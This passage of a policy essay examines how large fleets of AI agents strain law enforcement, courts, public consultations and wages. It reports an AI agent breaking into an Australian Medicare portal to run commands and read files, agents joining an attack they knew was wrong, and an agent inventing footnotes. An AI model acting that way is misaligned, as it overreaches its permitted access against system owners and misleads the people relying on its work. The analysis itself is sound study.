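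But a deployer with many agents is also easier to catch at least once. If its agents commit 100 violations, and each independently has a 5% chance of being detected, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will be. Investigators who obtain the deployer's records may then find the rest. If every investigation resolved 100 violations, an authority that can run 10,000 investigations could resolve a million violations. The limit of C ÷ V is therefore too pessimistic when many violations have a common source. The authority may also be able to order one correction that reaches every copy.

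All this depends on somebody noticing the violation and connecting it to a deployer. The chance of a sanction is really a product:

chance of a sanction = chance that someone notices × chance of tracing the act × chance that the authority then imposes a penalty

If people notice one violation in five, investigators trace half of those to a deployer, and the authority penalises half of those deployers, the chance of a sanction is 5%. That is as low as in the overloaded example, even though the authority may have staff to spare.

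### The Medicare portal

An Australian case from 2026 shows how an act can escape law enforcement at each of these stages. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards typical of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened using emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

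The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information, deleted anything, or set up continuing access.

Australian officials didn't notice when an OpenAI agent hacked a government health portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia,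 the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later during a daily check. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after the email, as Information Age reports. The government received its first notice 83 days after the act, and OpenAI had no duty to give any. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that notifying the government was voluntary and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

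OpenAI seems unlikely to face a penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but Arab48, citing the Associated Press, reports that it was unclear whether it had. Federal police told the parliamentary inquiry into AI that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese described the direct consequences as minor, and the low cost of the damage may partly explain the restraint.

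In this incident, the victim didn't detect the act, the company that detected it was free to keep quiet, and the law may not have covered it. There is no sign that a shortage of investigators contributed. One incident can't show how often this happens, and known cases probably make detection and disclosure look more reliable than they are, because the public hears of a case only when a victim notices or a company chooses to disclose it.

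### Supervising the companies that run the agents

OpenAI's review found something that the government had missed. This supports the argument that a regulator doesn't have to watch a billion agents if a few companies run most of them and keep records of what each one does.

An Australian cross-party parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI told the inquiry it had added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't.

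Supervision of this kind could raise all three probabilities in the product, since the company holding the records can notice an act, knows which customer's agent did it, and can shut the agent down. It would still be slow if it worked like the review of old runs that uncovered the Medicare breach. The supervisor needs to review runs while the agents are working, or soon after.

It is less certain that a few companies run most agents. According to Epoch AI, the five leading labs had only about 30% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025. Cloud companies run many of the other chips, and a regulator could supervise those companies too, but a cloud company usually knows less about what its customers' software is doing than an AI lab knows about its own agents.

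Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to supervise because a deployer can run one on private hardware, remove its safeguards and keep no records. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the gap stays that size, somebody will be able to run a human-level agent outside supervisors' view about four months after the first comparable one appears. For comparison, news of the Medicare breach took nearly three months to reach the government.

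An unsupervised deployer still has to find chips, electricity and a way to run the agents profitably, and large groups of chips are hard to hide. Supervising the main providers could therefore control most agents while leaving many small deployers unsupervised. That may be enough for everyday violations, but not for acts so harmful that even one must be prevented.

In a survey of experts published in August 2025, 86% judged existing Australian measures inadequate against misuse of open-weight models, and 80% judged them inadequate against unauthorised actions by agents. The figures come from *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release by Australians for AI Safety, which campaigns for regulation, so they are better evidence of the direction of opinion than of its exact strength.

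### Police can use agents too

Enforcement capacity could grow beyond 10,000 investigations. Regulators can use the same agents that deployers use to search a company's accounts, and governments can start copies as quickly as anyone else if they have the money and the chips. If violations and capacity grew at the same rate from the same date, the chance of a sanction would stay the same.

Aguirre expects law enforcement to automate more slowly than criminals do. The likely reasons are that police have to buy equipment through public tenders, respect suspects' rights and produce evidence that a court will accept, while fraudsters do not.

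Even a fixed delay has a lasting cost. Suppose violations start growing at a steady rate from 20,000 a year, and capacity starts growing at the same rate from 10,000 but some time later. Once both are growing, the chance of a sanction is:

0.5 ÷ (yearly growth factor)^(delay in years)

| Growth per year | No delay | Six months' delay | One year's delay | Two years' delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50% | 35% | 25% | 12.5% |
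| 5-fold | 50% | 22% | 10% | 2% |

At fivefold growth, a one-year delay is enough to bring the 200,000 businesses in the earlier example to their tipping point. The chance of a sanction recovers only if enforcement then grows faster than violations, or if violations stop growing. A two-year delay at twofold growth does less harm than a one-year delay at fivefold growth. Slowing the growth of agents therefore helps even if police don't catch up completely, because it reduces the harm from any given delay.

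Better use of data can offset some of this. New York City's analysts combined records from different departments to predict which buildings were breaking safety rules, and made inspections about five times as effective. If the number of agents grew fivefold each year, an equal improvement in investigating them would make up for a single year's growth. Predictive methods can also seem more accurate than they are, because police who look hardest where they made arrests before will make more arrests there, and the new records will seem to confirm that they were right.

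Speed is a problem for defenders as well as detectives. HeadTopics quotes Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, as saying that the time between detecting a software weakness and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. No prosecution can move that fast. Burke said governments should use AI to find weaknesses first, which would reduce violations without the need for investigations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports one such case from October 2026, when the government took several websites offline and patched them urgently after researchers used AI to find weaknesses in a popular programming language.

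### Identifiers, law-following agents and liability

Other proposals would make each investigation easier or reduce the number needed. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving identifiers to running AI systems, so that people who deal with an agent can look up information about it. A register could link each identifier to a responsible deployer, as a vehicle register links each number plate to a car's keeper.

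An identifier helps trace an agent only after somebody notices what it did. If the agent on the Medicare portal had carried one, Services Australia could have found out whose it was on 19 June, but nobody there knew anything was wrong, so nobody would have looked. Criminals would leave the identifier off or steal another deployer's, so the scheme works best if websites and banks refuse agents that can't prove who is responsible for them. That would give honest deployers a good reason to register, but it would also make it easier to track people through the agents they use.

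*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers design agents to obey the law, even when their deployer tells them to break it. Of these proposals, it is the best suited to large numbers of agents, because the authorities don't have to do anything when an agent refuses. If the 180,000 responsive businesses in the example all used agents that refused to break the rule, violations would fall to 20,000 and investigators would again have a 50% chance of reaching each remaining violator.

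The Medicare case shows a difficulty with this idea, because observers couldn't agree even afterwards whether the act was illegal, and an agent would have had to decide for itself in the middle of the task. Agents could ask when in doubt, but a fleet that asks about every doubtful case needs many people to answer. Knowing the rule may not be enough either, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident recognised that their attack was wrong and took part anyway. A deployer who runs an open-weight model could also remove its obedience through further training.

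Strict liability would make a deployer pay for harm its agents cause even if it took reasonable care. Victims would not have to prove negligence, which is hard to do when the decision was made inside a neural network that nobody fully understands. Aguirre would reserve strict liability for the most capable and autonomous systems, which might exempt a very large fleet of less capable agents. A rule designed to account for the number of agents would also depend on the size of the fleet.

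Liability, like a fine, works only if the act can be traced to the deployer, and the deployer must also have enough money to pay. It deters in proportion to the damage. The Medicare breach did little measurable harm, so even if OpenAI had been certain to have to compensate Australia, it would have paid almost nothing. For dangerous acts that do no damage, a fixed penalty or a duty to report gives a company a stronger reason to take care.

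### What the law requires so far

By the end of 2026, governments had made more progress on reporting and liability than on identifiers or the design of agents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law defines these incidents mainly by death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it would probably not cover one like the Medicare breach. Another Californian law, AB 316, bars anyone sued over an AI system they developed, modified or used from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

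The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, it makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects without proof of fault. That comes close to strict liability for some developers, but it doesn't cover everything a deployer's agents might do. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, but the database lists products rather than running copies. Neither law requires an agent to carry an identifier or to refuse an illegal instruction.

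Australia plans to go further. On 10 November 2026, its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the Medicare breach. Albanese said they included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only to "consider" it. The review also suggests a "failure to prevent" offence. As Information Age describes it, a company would commit this offence if it was responsible for developing a model that did harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company intended the act.

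The government also wants a regulator that can impose significant penalties on companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics. Without that protection, a company that discovers its own agent's violation, as OpenAI did, would have a reason to stop looking for violations. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027.

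The plan depends on people who can test models and investigate incidents. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked the government where the plan accounted for those people and how anyone would know they could do the job.

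## Can courts, agencies and public consultations absorb the volume?

Agents can overload an institution without breaking any rule. Anyone may sue a company, comment on a planned regulation or report a software fault, and somebody has to read what arrives. Institutions rarely limit how often people do these things, but each one takes an evening or a month, and most people would rather spend that time on something else.

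Aguirre writes that some social systems depend on certain activities staying costly or laborious, and that advanced AI could upset these systems by suddenly making those activities trivially easy. In a footnote, he asks what happens to the courts if lawsuits are "nearly-free to file".

### Effort as a filter

American federal district courts receive about 300,000 new civil lawsuits a year, roughly one for every 1,100 residents, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. If one resident in a hundred filed a suit each year, the courts would receive 3.4 million, about eleven times as many. Congress sets the number of judges, and it has only had to provide enough for the suits that people will make the effort to file.

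Officials can also learn something from the effort a submission took. Someone who spends a weekend on a complaint probably believes in it, and a clerk who receives a long, orderly document can guess that a serious person wrote it. Once an agent can write the same document in a minute, the clerk can infer almost nothing about the sender from its length and neatness. But effort was never a fair filter, because it keeps out people with strong claims who work two jobs or struggle with legal English, as well as people with weak claims who expect little in return.

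In an office that is already busy, even a small increase can cause long delays. Suppose the staff can handle an average of m cases a day and an average of a cases arrive, with arrivals and handling times both varying at random. In the simplest model of a queue:

average days from arrival to decision = 1 ÷ (m − a)

If an office can handle 100 cases a day and 90 arrive, a case takes a tenth of a day on average. If 99 arrive, it takes a full day, so a 10% increase in arrivals makes the average case take ten times as long. If more than 100 arrive each day, the backlog keeps growing. With 110 arrivals a day, it reaches 3,650 cases after a year, and a new case waits more than a month.

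The same sensitivity means that a small increase in capacity can greatly shorten delays. When 99 cases arrive each day, raising capacity from 100 to 110 cases a day cuts the average delay from a day to about two hours. Staff in real offices also work faster when the backlog grows, which the model does not include. This keeps delays down but gives each case less attention, so a short queue is weak evidence that an institution is coping.

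### Lawsuits without lawyers

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) counts the civil cases in US federal courts in which someone other than a prisoner appeared without a lawyer. These averaged about 23,200 a year from 2005 to 2022, or 11% of cases. In the 2025 fiscal year there were 41,490, which is 79% more than that average and 16.8% of cases. *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) gives a later count of 29,323 for 2026 as of May. If that covers the fiscal year, which starts in October, the full-year total would be between 44,000 and 50,000, another increase.

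Nobody has proved that AI caused the increase. Everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no comparison group, and Shah and Levy don't claim to have identified a causal effect. Their circumstantial evidence is good, though. The share had been stable for two decades. The rise is concentrated in cases where writing the complaint is most of the work, such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, and is almost absent from patent and securities cases. In all but six states, the 2025 count exceeded the highest year on record before AI. In a sample of 1,600 complaints, a program that detects AI-written text flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The program can't detect people who wrote their own complaint after a chatbot told them they had a case. AI very likely accounts for much of the rise, but exactly how much is unknown.

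So far, the courts still resolve about the same proportion of self-represented cases within 180 days as they did before the pandemic. But each case now involves more work. A typical case used to generate 16.9 docket entries, such as motions, responses and orders, in its first 180 days. By the second quarter of 2025 it generated 23.3. The number of cases had also grown, so the total number of entries per court from self-represented cases was 158% above its old average.

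The courts thus handled more than twice as much paper in the same time, and the data don't show how. Judges may have worked longer or given each filing less thought. They may also have had some spare capacity, since these cases were originally only about a tenth of the caseload. Shah and Levy compare the courts with the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which received five times its usual number of submissions in February 2023 and closed to new ones for a while. If the courts run out of spare capacity, they will have fewer options than a magazine, which can stop taking submissions or hire editors. Federal courts have to hear the cases people bring, and only Congress can create more judgeships.

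Defendants bear some of the cost too. Employment suits by people without lawyers rose 49% in 2025, according to a count by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, cited in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026). An employer usually has to pay a lawyer to answer even a hopeless complaint.

Shah and Levy expect a larger increase in state courts, which handle over 90% of American civil litigation, but they did not measure it. State courts have simpler rules, and their typical filing fee is about half the federal fee of $405.

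### Good reports can be harder to handle than bad ones

AI's part is easier to see at curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on perhaps thirty billion phones, cars and other devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, checks reports of possible security flaws with a small team. The project used to pay for valid reports, and in 2025 it received a flood of AI-written ones describing flaws that did not exist. LWN, a news site for free software, recounts how Stenberg tried to keep such reports out. He required people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. The project stopped paying for reports at the start of February 2026.

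By April the junk had gone, Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Between 15% and 16% of reports identified a real vulnerability, a share at least as high as before AI. He thinks people working with AI wrote almost all the reports, judging by their wording and by how often several people send the same detailed finding. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. A month later, in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he put the rate at four to five times that of 2024, or more than one a day.

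Stenberg found this harder to cope with than the junk. His team can dismiss an invented flaw once they recognize it, but a real one needs a patch, an investigation of when the bug appeared, a public advisory and a conversation with whoever found it. He already worked 50-hour weeks, and wrote that he was now working more than ever and might have to cut back for his health. He explained that the backlog would grow unless the team handled reports about as fast as they arrived. The project expected to publish at least 60 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 in its entire history to that May.

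These reports would have passed a per-agent comparison. On average they were as good as those that people used to write alone, and every valid one made curl safer. The only problem was how many there were. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in a poll that they saw the same trend. He calls the poll unscientific, and maintainers with complaints were the most likely to answer.

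The reports should continue, because attackers can use the same tools to find the same flaws, and a maintainer who hears about a flaw can at least fix it. Stenberg would like the companies that rely on curl to pay for more developers but doubts they will.

### Conferences and job applications

The evidence that AI is responsible is weaker elsewhere. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, rose from about 10,400 in 2022 to 21,600 in 2025. But they had also nearly tripled between 2017 and 2020, before chatbots could write papers, because the field was growing, so chatbots may not explain the recent rise. Some conferences now require authors to review other people's papers so that the number of reviewers rises with the number of submissions, which works as long as authors are people with time to review.

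LinkedIn reported in 2025 that job applications through its site had grown by more than 45% in a year, to about 11,000 a minute. Applicants can now have AI write a different letter for every job. One-click forms and a shortage of vacancies would also raise the number, and the total doesn't separate these causes.

In most of these cases, a person still seems to decide whether to send each item. People who use AI to write lawsuits want only a limited number of them. A deployer who set a thousand agents to look for grounds to sue its competitors would not be limited in the same way, so the increases measured so far are a poor guide to what happens when agents start the process themselves.

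### Code review inside companies

A company can hire staff and change its procedures at will, so it should be able to absorb extra work more easily than a court. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The chief measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they are merged. The study used records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers.

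| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| All pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share that developers merged | 91% | 85% |

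The company met its target, with 2.09 times as many pull requests per developer, largely by having AI take over the reviewing. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total volume tripled, so the number without human review rose about ninefold. Human reviewers also did more in total. They commented on about two thirds more pull requests, but most of their extra work was approving changes without comment.

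He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change did not rise. These results are encouraging for the prospect of AI checking code as well as writing it, but a merge rate means less once reviewers have become more lenient, and neither measure would detect code that works today but will be hard to maintain in three years. The company also had an unlimited budget for AI tools and chose to adopt them, so the researchers regard the gain as an upper bound for other firms. Their preferred estimate is that AI itself multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 and that company-wide changes account for the rest of the increase.

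In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers report that the volume and size of AI-assisted changes tire them out and lead them to review superficially or not at all. At least one company, StrongDM, has removed this bottleneck by forbidding people to review its agents' code.

Most companies have kept it, and it limits how much of the extra code reaches the public. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers who adopted three successive kinds of AI tool. Together the tools raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180%. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, and the number of finished releases by only 30%. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, notes that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for fully autonomous agents,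 because these can't release software directly. The fairer comparison with the 30% is therefore the rise in commits without those agents, which was 140%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the later stages, where extra code is a poor substitute for human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that code and human effort are useful only in fixed proportions. If the two start out equally important and human effort stays the same, an elasticity of 0.25 means that doubling the code yields 21% more finished output, and unlimited code yields only 26% more.

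Customers may be another bottleneck. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total use of new apps didn't increase, and a larger share of them failed to find even a modest audience. Either the additional apps are poor or people have no time to discover them.

Slow human review inside companies protects outside institutions, since a regulator or an app store sees a 30% increase in volume instead of a 140% one. But every company has a reason to remove that delay, as the firm with the doubled target did, and the extra volume then reaches the next institution.

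### When institutions count heads

A court that receives a thousand identical complaints can read one and apply the answer to the rest, but duplicates can distort the result when an institution counts responses. A petition on the British Parliament's website gets a government response at 10,000 signatures and is considered for debate at 100,000, and signing requires only a name, an email address and a postcode. Online shops rank products by the number and average of their reviews. Neither system has strong proof that each signature or review comes from a different person.

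People exploited this weakness before modern AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all websites alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student submitted 7.7 million of them with ordinary automated software.

Much of that fakery was easy to recognise afterwards because it repeated the same wording. Language models can word every comment differently, which removes that clue. A million 165-word comments come to about 220 million tokens, or one second of OpenAI's output in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate.

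The law requires American agencies to answer the significant arguments in public comments. They are not supposed to count comments as votes, so a million comments making the same argument should count as one argument. Large numbers of fake comments therefore shouldn't decide the outcome by themselves, but they can make useful comments harder to find and mislead journalists who report the totals.

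Elections do depend on how many voters each side has. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Bostrom and Shulman ask how "one person, one vote" could survive if voters could be copied. Agents can't vote in public elections today, so the question arises only if a future society decides that some digital minds deserve political rights. Suppose an electorate of a million in that society split 510,000 to 490,000. The losing side could then win by paying for 20,001 copies of a digital voter who agreed with it, so political power would go to whoever could pay for the most chips.

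A legislature could make all copies of one mind share a single vote. This would remove the incentive to make copies for extra votes, but two copies that have lived apart for twenty years may disagree about everything, and each would have only half a human's vote. Alternatively, it could register new voters only after a delay of many years, as childhood does now, but a patient and wealthy party could still create copies well in advance. Keeping the vote for humans is simpler, and is easy to defend as long as there is no good reason to think that agents have interests of their own.

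### Using AI to read what AI writes

Courts and agencies can also use AI, and their capacity would then grow with the supply of chips. An agency could have a model sort a million comments by argument and give officials a list of the distinct points, with examples. Flooding a consultation would gain the sender very little if officials worked from such a list.

Stenberg's team already uses AI reviewers alongside human reviewers to check proposed changes to curl, and he says the code would be worse without the AI ones. AI scanning tools also led to 200 to 300 fixes in eight to ten months. These fixes removed flaws before outsiders could report them, which saves more work than sorting the reports would.

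Human judgement is still the limiting resource. A scan of curl with Claude Mythos listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. The team spent several hours reviewing them and accepted one. A triage system that made similar errors would give people much unnecessary work. If it used the same trained model as the agents writing the reports, it might also miss the same errors they do.

Even perfect triage only delays the overload. Suppose a model discarded every curl report except the 16% that describe a real vulnerability. If the number of reports then grew sixfold, the team would face about as many as before it had the model, and every one would need a patch. Institutions could keep up indefinitely only if AI handled the whole case, including the decision.

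Automated decisions may be acceptable where mistakes are easy to reverse, as with parking fines, if people can appeal to a human. But the effort of appealing currently keeps the number of appeals down. If 5% of people appeal against 10,000 automated decisions, human officials hear 500 cases. If everyone's agent routinely appeals, officials hear all 10,000, so automation saves them no work.

### People who could not afford to sue before

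A fair institution should welcome some of the new volume. Shah and Levy consider whether the plaintiffs in the extra federal court cases would never have sued without AI or would otherwise have hired a lawyer. The number of cases with lawyers has not fallen, which fits the first possibility better, although new clients could have replaced those who stopped using lawyers.

How much good this has done depends on whether the new plaintiffs have valid claims. ABA Journal cites a study in which self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. In 2025 they brought about 19,500 more cases than they used to. If 4% of those succeed, around 780 more people a year will win, and judges and defendants will have to handle about 18,700 more cases that fail. A count of wins may miss plaintiffs who settle.

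*The New Pro Se* (2026), a separate analysis of about 2.8 million federal filings, finds no increase in the rate at which self-represented plaintiffs win, so AI doesn't yet seem to have improved their odds. Judges are more likely to dismiss complaints that appear AI-written, and those cases tend to end earlier. A chatbot can evidently make a complaint look right without making it a good case. A model that told people frankly when they had no claim would help both them and the courts, and would filter out weak cases better than the tedium of drafting does.

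### Fees and proof of personhood

When agents take over the effort of drafting, an institution can limit filings by charging fees. The total charge grows with the number of filings, so one federal lawsuit costs $405 in fees and a thousand cost $405,000. However, filings without lawyers rose by 79% while that fee was in place, so the work of drafting had probably deterred many people more than the fee did. A fee high enough to have the same effect as that work would shut out poor plaintiffs first. Courts can waive fees for people who prove that they are poor, but somebody has to check the applications, which agents can also write.

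A refundable deposit is easier on people with good cases. Suppose a software project takes $50 with each security report and returns it if the flaw is real. Someone whose reports are right 15% of the time loses $42.50 per report on average, while an expert who is right 90% of the time loses $5. The expert still needs $50 up front, and a beginner with one honest but mistaken finding may decide not to report it. Stenberg's project instead abolished its reward, so a false report could no longer earn money. Junk reports disappeared soon afterwards, but AI models were improving in the same months, so it is hard to say how much the change in incentives achieved.

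Proof-of-personhood credentials would instead limit each person to one identity. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold a credential. Cryptography can then let the holder prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing which one, and still stop them from using it there twice. That would prevent a banned user from returning under a new name, and would have prevented one student from posing as 7.7 million people.

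The privacy of such a system depends on how honestly the issuer runs it. A whistleblower or a dissident might reasonably refuse to trust a government's promise that it can't link the credential to a name. People without identity documents or a suitable phone might not get a credential, and poor people might sell or rent theirs.

A credential also only lets agencies count the people behind the comments. Its holder can still lend it to an agent, which could then legitimately submit comments in high volume. American agencies issue roughly 3,000 final rules a year. If one adult in a hundred had an agent comment on each, the agencies would receive about 8 billion comments a year from 2.7 million real people. An annual allowance of, say, ten comments per person would reduce that to 27 million. People would then have to choose which rules to comment on, as they did when writing a comment took an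 evening.

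## What happens to jobs and wages when the supply of labour grows this fast?

AI agents will compete for work with people who live on their wages, but they may also make the economy larger, with more work in it. Economists disagree about which effect will be stronger. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what agents will be able to do and how scarce the chips that run them will be.

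### Agents as extra workers

The simplest approach is to treat an AI agent as one more worker. Economists often describe a country's output with a formula called the Cobb-Douglas function:

output = technology × capital^a × labour^(1 − a)

Capital means machines, buildings, roads and other equipment. The exponent a is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, roughly a third in most rich countries. Employers who compete for staff end up paying about what one more worker adds to output, so:

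wage = (1 − a) × technology × (capital ÷ labour)^a

Wages therefore depend on how much capital there is for each worker. A bakery with two ovens gains less from its tenth baker than from its third. If capital stays fixed, doubling labour cuts wages by 21%, to 2^(−1/3) of their old level, and a tenfold increase cuts them by 54%. If capital grows as fast as labour, wages don't change.

The table applies this to the world's workforce of roughly 3.6 billion people, with capital fixed.

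| AI workforce, in worker-equivalents | Increase in the world's labour | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 0.2% | −0.06% |
| 300 million | 8% | −2.6% |
| 1 billion | 28% | −7.8% |
| 3.6 billion | 100% | −21% |
| 32.4 billion | 900% | −54% |

The first row is Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI's chips in 2025. Someone earning $50,000 a year would lose about $32, and even that assumes the agents could do any job, which they can't. But an AI workforce that grew fivefold a year would go from 7 million to 3.6 billion in just under four years. Nobody can double the world's factories and railways in that time, so capital would probably grow more slowly than the workforce.

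Total output rises even when wages fall. Suppose an economy produces 100, with 67 going to workers and 33 to the owners of capital. If agents double the supply of labour and capital stays fixed, output rises to 159. The owners of capital, the human workers and the agents' deployers then receive 53 each. The workers have lost 14 while the economy has gained 59, and a 13% tax on the other two groups' income would cover the workers' loss. Whether a government would collect such a tax is a political question.

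A worldwide average also hides what could happen in one occupation. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), so 7 million worker-equivalents writing software would outnumber those engineers four to one. The effect on the engineers' pay would depend on how much more software customers bought as it became cheaper. If the price halved and customers bought three times as much, they would spend 50% more in total, and engineers who direct agents might do well. If customers bought only a fifth more, their spending would fall by 40%.

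### A ceiling on pay

The Cobb-Douglas formula leaves out the cost of running an agent, which limits a person's pay wherever AI is a full substitute for that person. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's debugging for at most $10, a fraction of the engineer's pay. If GPT-5 could do everything the engineer does, employers would soon stop paying the engineer more than $10 an hour.

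The ceiling also falls over time. If the cost of a fixed level of performance kept falling by a factor of 13 each year, a ceiling of $10 an hour would drop to 77 cents after one year. Employers in the United States can't legally pay that little, because the federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour. Engineers in this position would therefore lose their jobs instead of taking a pay cut. Contracts, habit and the time firms need to reorganise would delay this.

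Deployers have a reason to keep adding agents as long as each one earns more than it costs to run. That would push wages down towards the ceiling, though getting there could take an enormous number of agents. Suppose people earn $30 an hour and an equally able agent costs $10. By the formula, wages fall to $10, a third of their old level, only when there is 27 times as much labour for the same capital, which would take about 94 billion worker-equivalents. Wages in a single occupation could reach the ceiling much sooner.

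Real software engineers still earn far more than $10 an hour because agents can do only part of their job. Suppose a repair takes an engineer ten hours, eight of them debugging and two spent finding out what the customer wants and checking the result. At $75 an hour, the repair costs $750. If an agent does the debugging for $40, the repair costs $190. The engineer would then stay fully employed only if customers ordered five times as many repairs, which is possible after a price cut of about 75% but far from certain.

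But each of the engineer's remaining hours has become more valuable. A customer willing to pay $750 for a repair would, if necessary, pay $355 an hour for the two hours of work that no agent can do, though competition between engineers would keep the actual rate lower. If an agent learned to do that work too, the ceiling would apply to the whole job. Pay could therefore rise for years while AI improved and then fall quickly.

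### How much work stays hard to automate

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh study this pattern for a whole economy in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They divide work into tasks of varying complexity that complement one another, so an economy needs some of each. Machines take over the simpler tasks first. Until automation reaches a certain threshold, labour stays scarce relative to capital and wages stay high. Beyond that threshold, too many people compete for the remaining tasks, and wages can collapse even before machines can do everything.

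In their model, the long-run outcome depends on how many very complex tasks there are. If people can always find harder work that machines cannot yet do, and automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever. But if there is a limit to how complex people's work can be, and machines reach it, wages collapse. Rapid investment in capital can delay the collapse by keeping labour scarce for longer.

Nobody knows how many hard tasks there are, and tests can be misleading. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, a set of realistic job tasks that OpenAI assembled with hundreds of professionals. But in February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI gave leading agents three tasks from an ordinary week at work. One agent built a web interface for an economic model but got many of the numbers wrong. Another wrote an article that needed so many corrections that the researcher would rather have started again.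 A third, asked to publish a finished article, made up the footnotes.

The researcher gave agents an even chance of managing each of these tasks by a date that ranged, depending on the task, from late 2027 to early 2029. Even then, the researcher expected to keep the job for a while and do other things. For example, if an agent can prepare the questions for an interview, the interviewer contributes mainly by asking good follow-up questions. This kind of shift has happened often enough that forecasts of sudden job loss look too certain, but it can continue only while workers have other tasks to move to.

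In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo assumes that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work, and examines what happens as the amount of computation grows. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy must have more of to keep growing, from accessory work, which it can grow without. In his model, the economy automates all of the bottleneck work but may leave some accessory work to people.

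Wages in Restrepo's model settle at the value of the computation it would take to replace a worker. This ceiling need not be low, because computation might still be valuable. But labour's share of income shrinks, because output keeps growing with the supply of computation while the number of human workers hardly changes. Suppose wages stay at $50,000 a year while output per worker grows from $75,000 to $7.5 million. Workers can buy as much as before, but their share of income falls from two thirds to less than 1%.

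### Scarce chips

The economics writer Noah Smith is more optimistic. In *Plentiful, High-Paying Jobs in the Age of AI* (2024), he argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every one of them. His reason is comparative advantage, the principle that everyone gains when each party does the work for which it gives up least. Chips running an agent on one job can't be used for another, so it could still make sense to leave some jobs to people.

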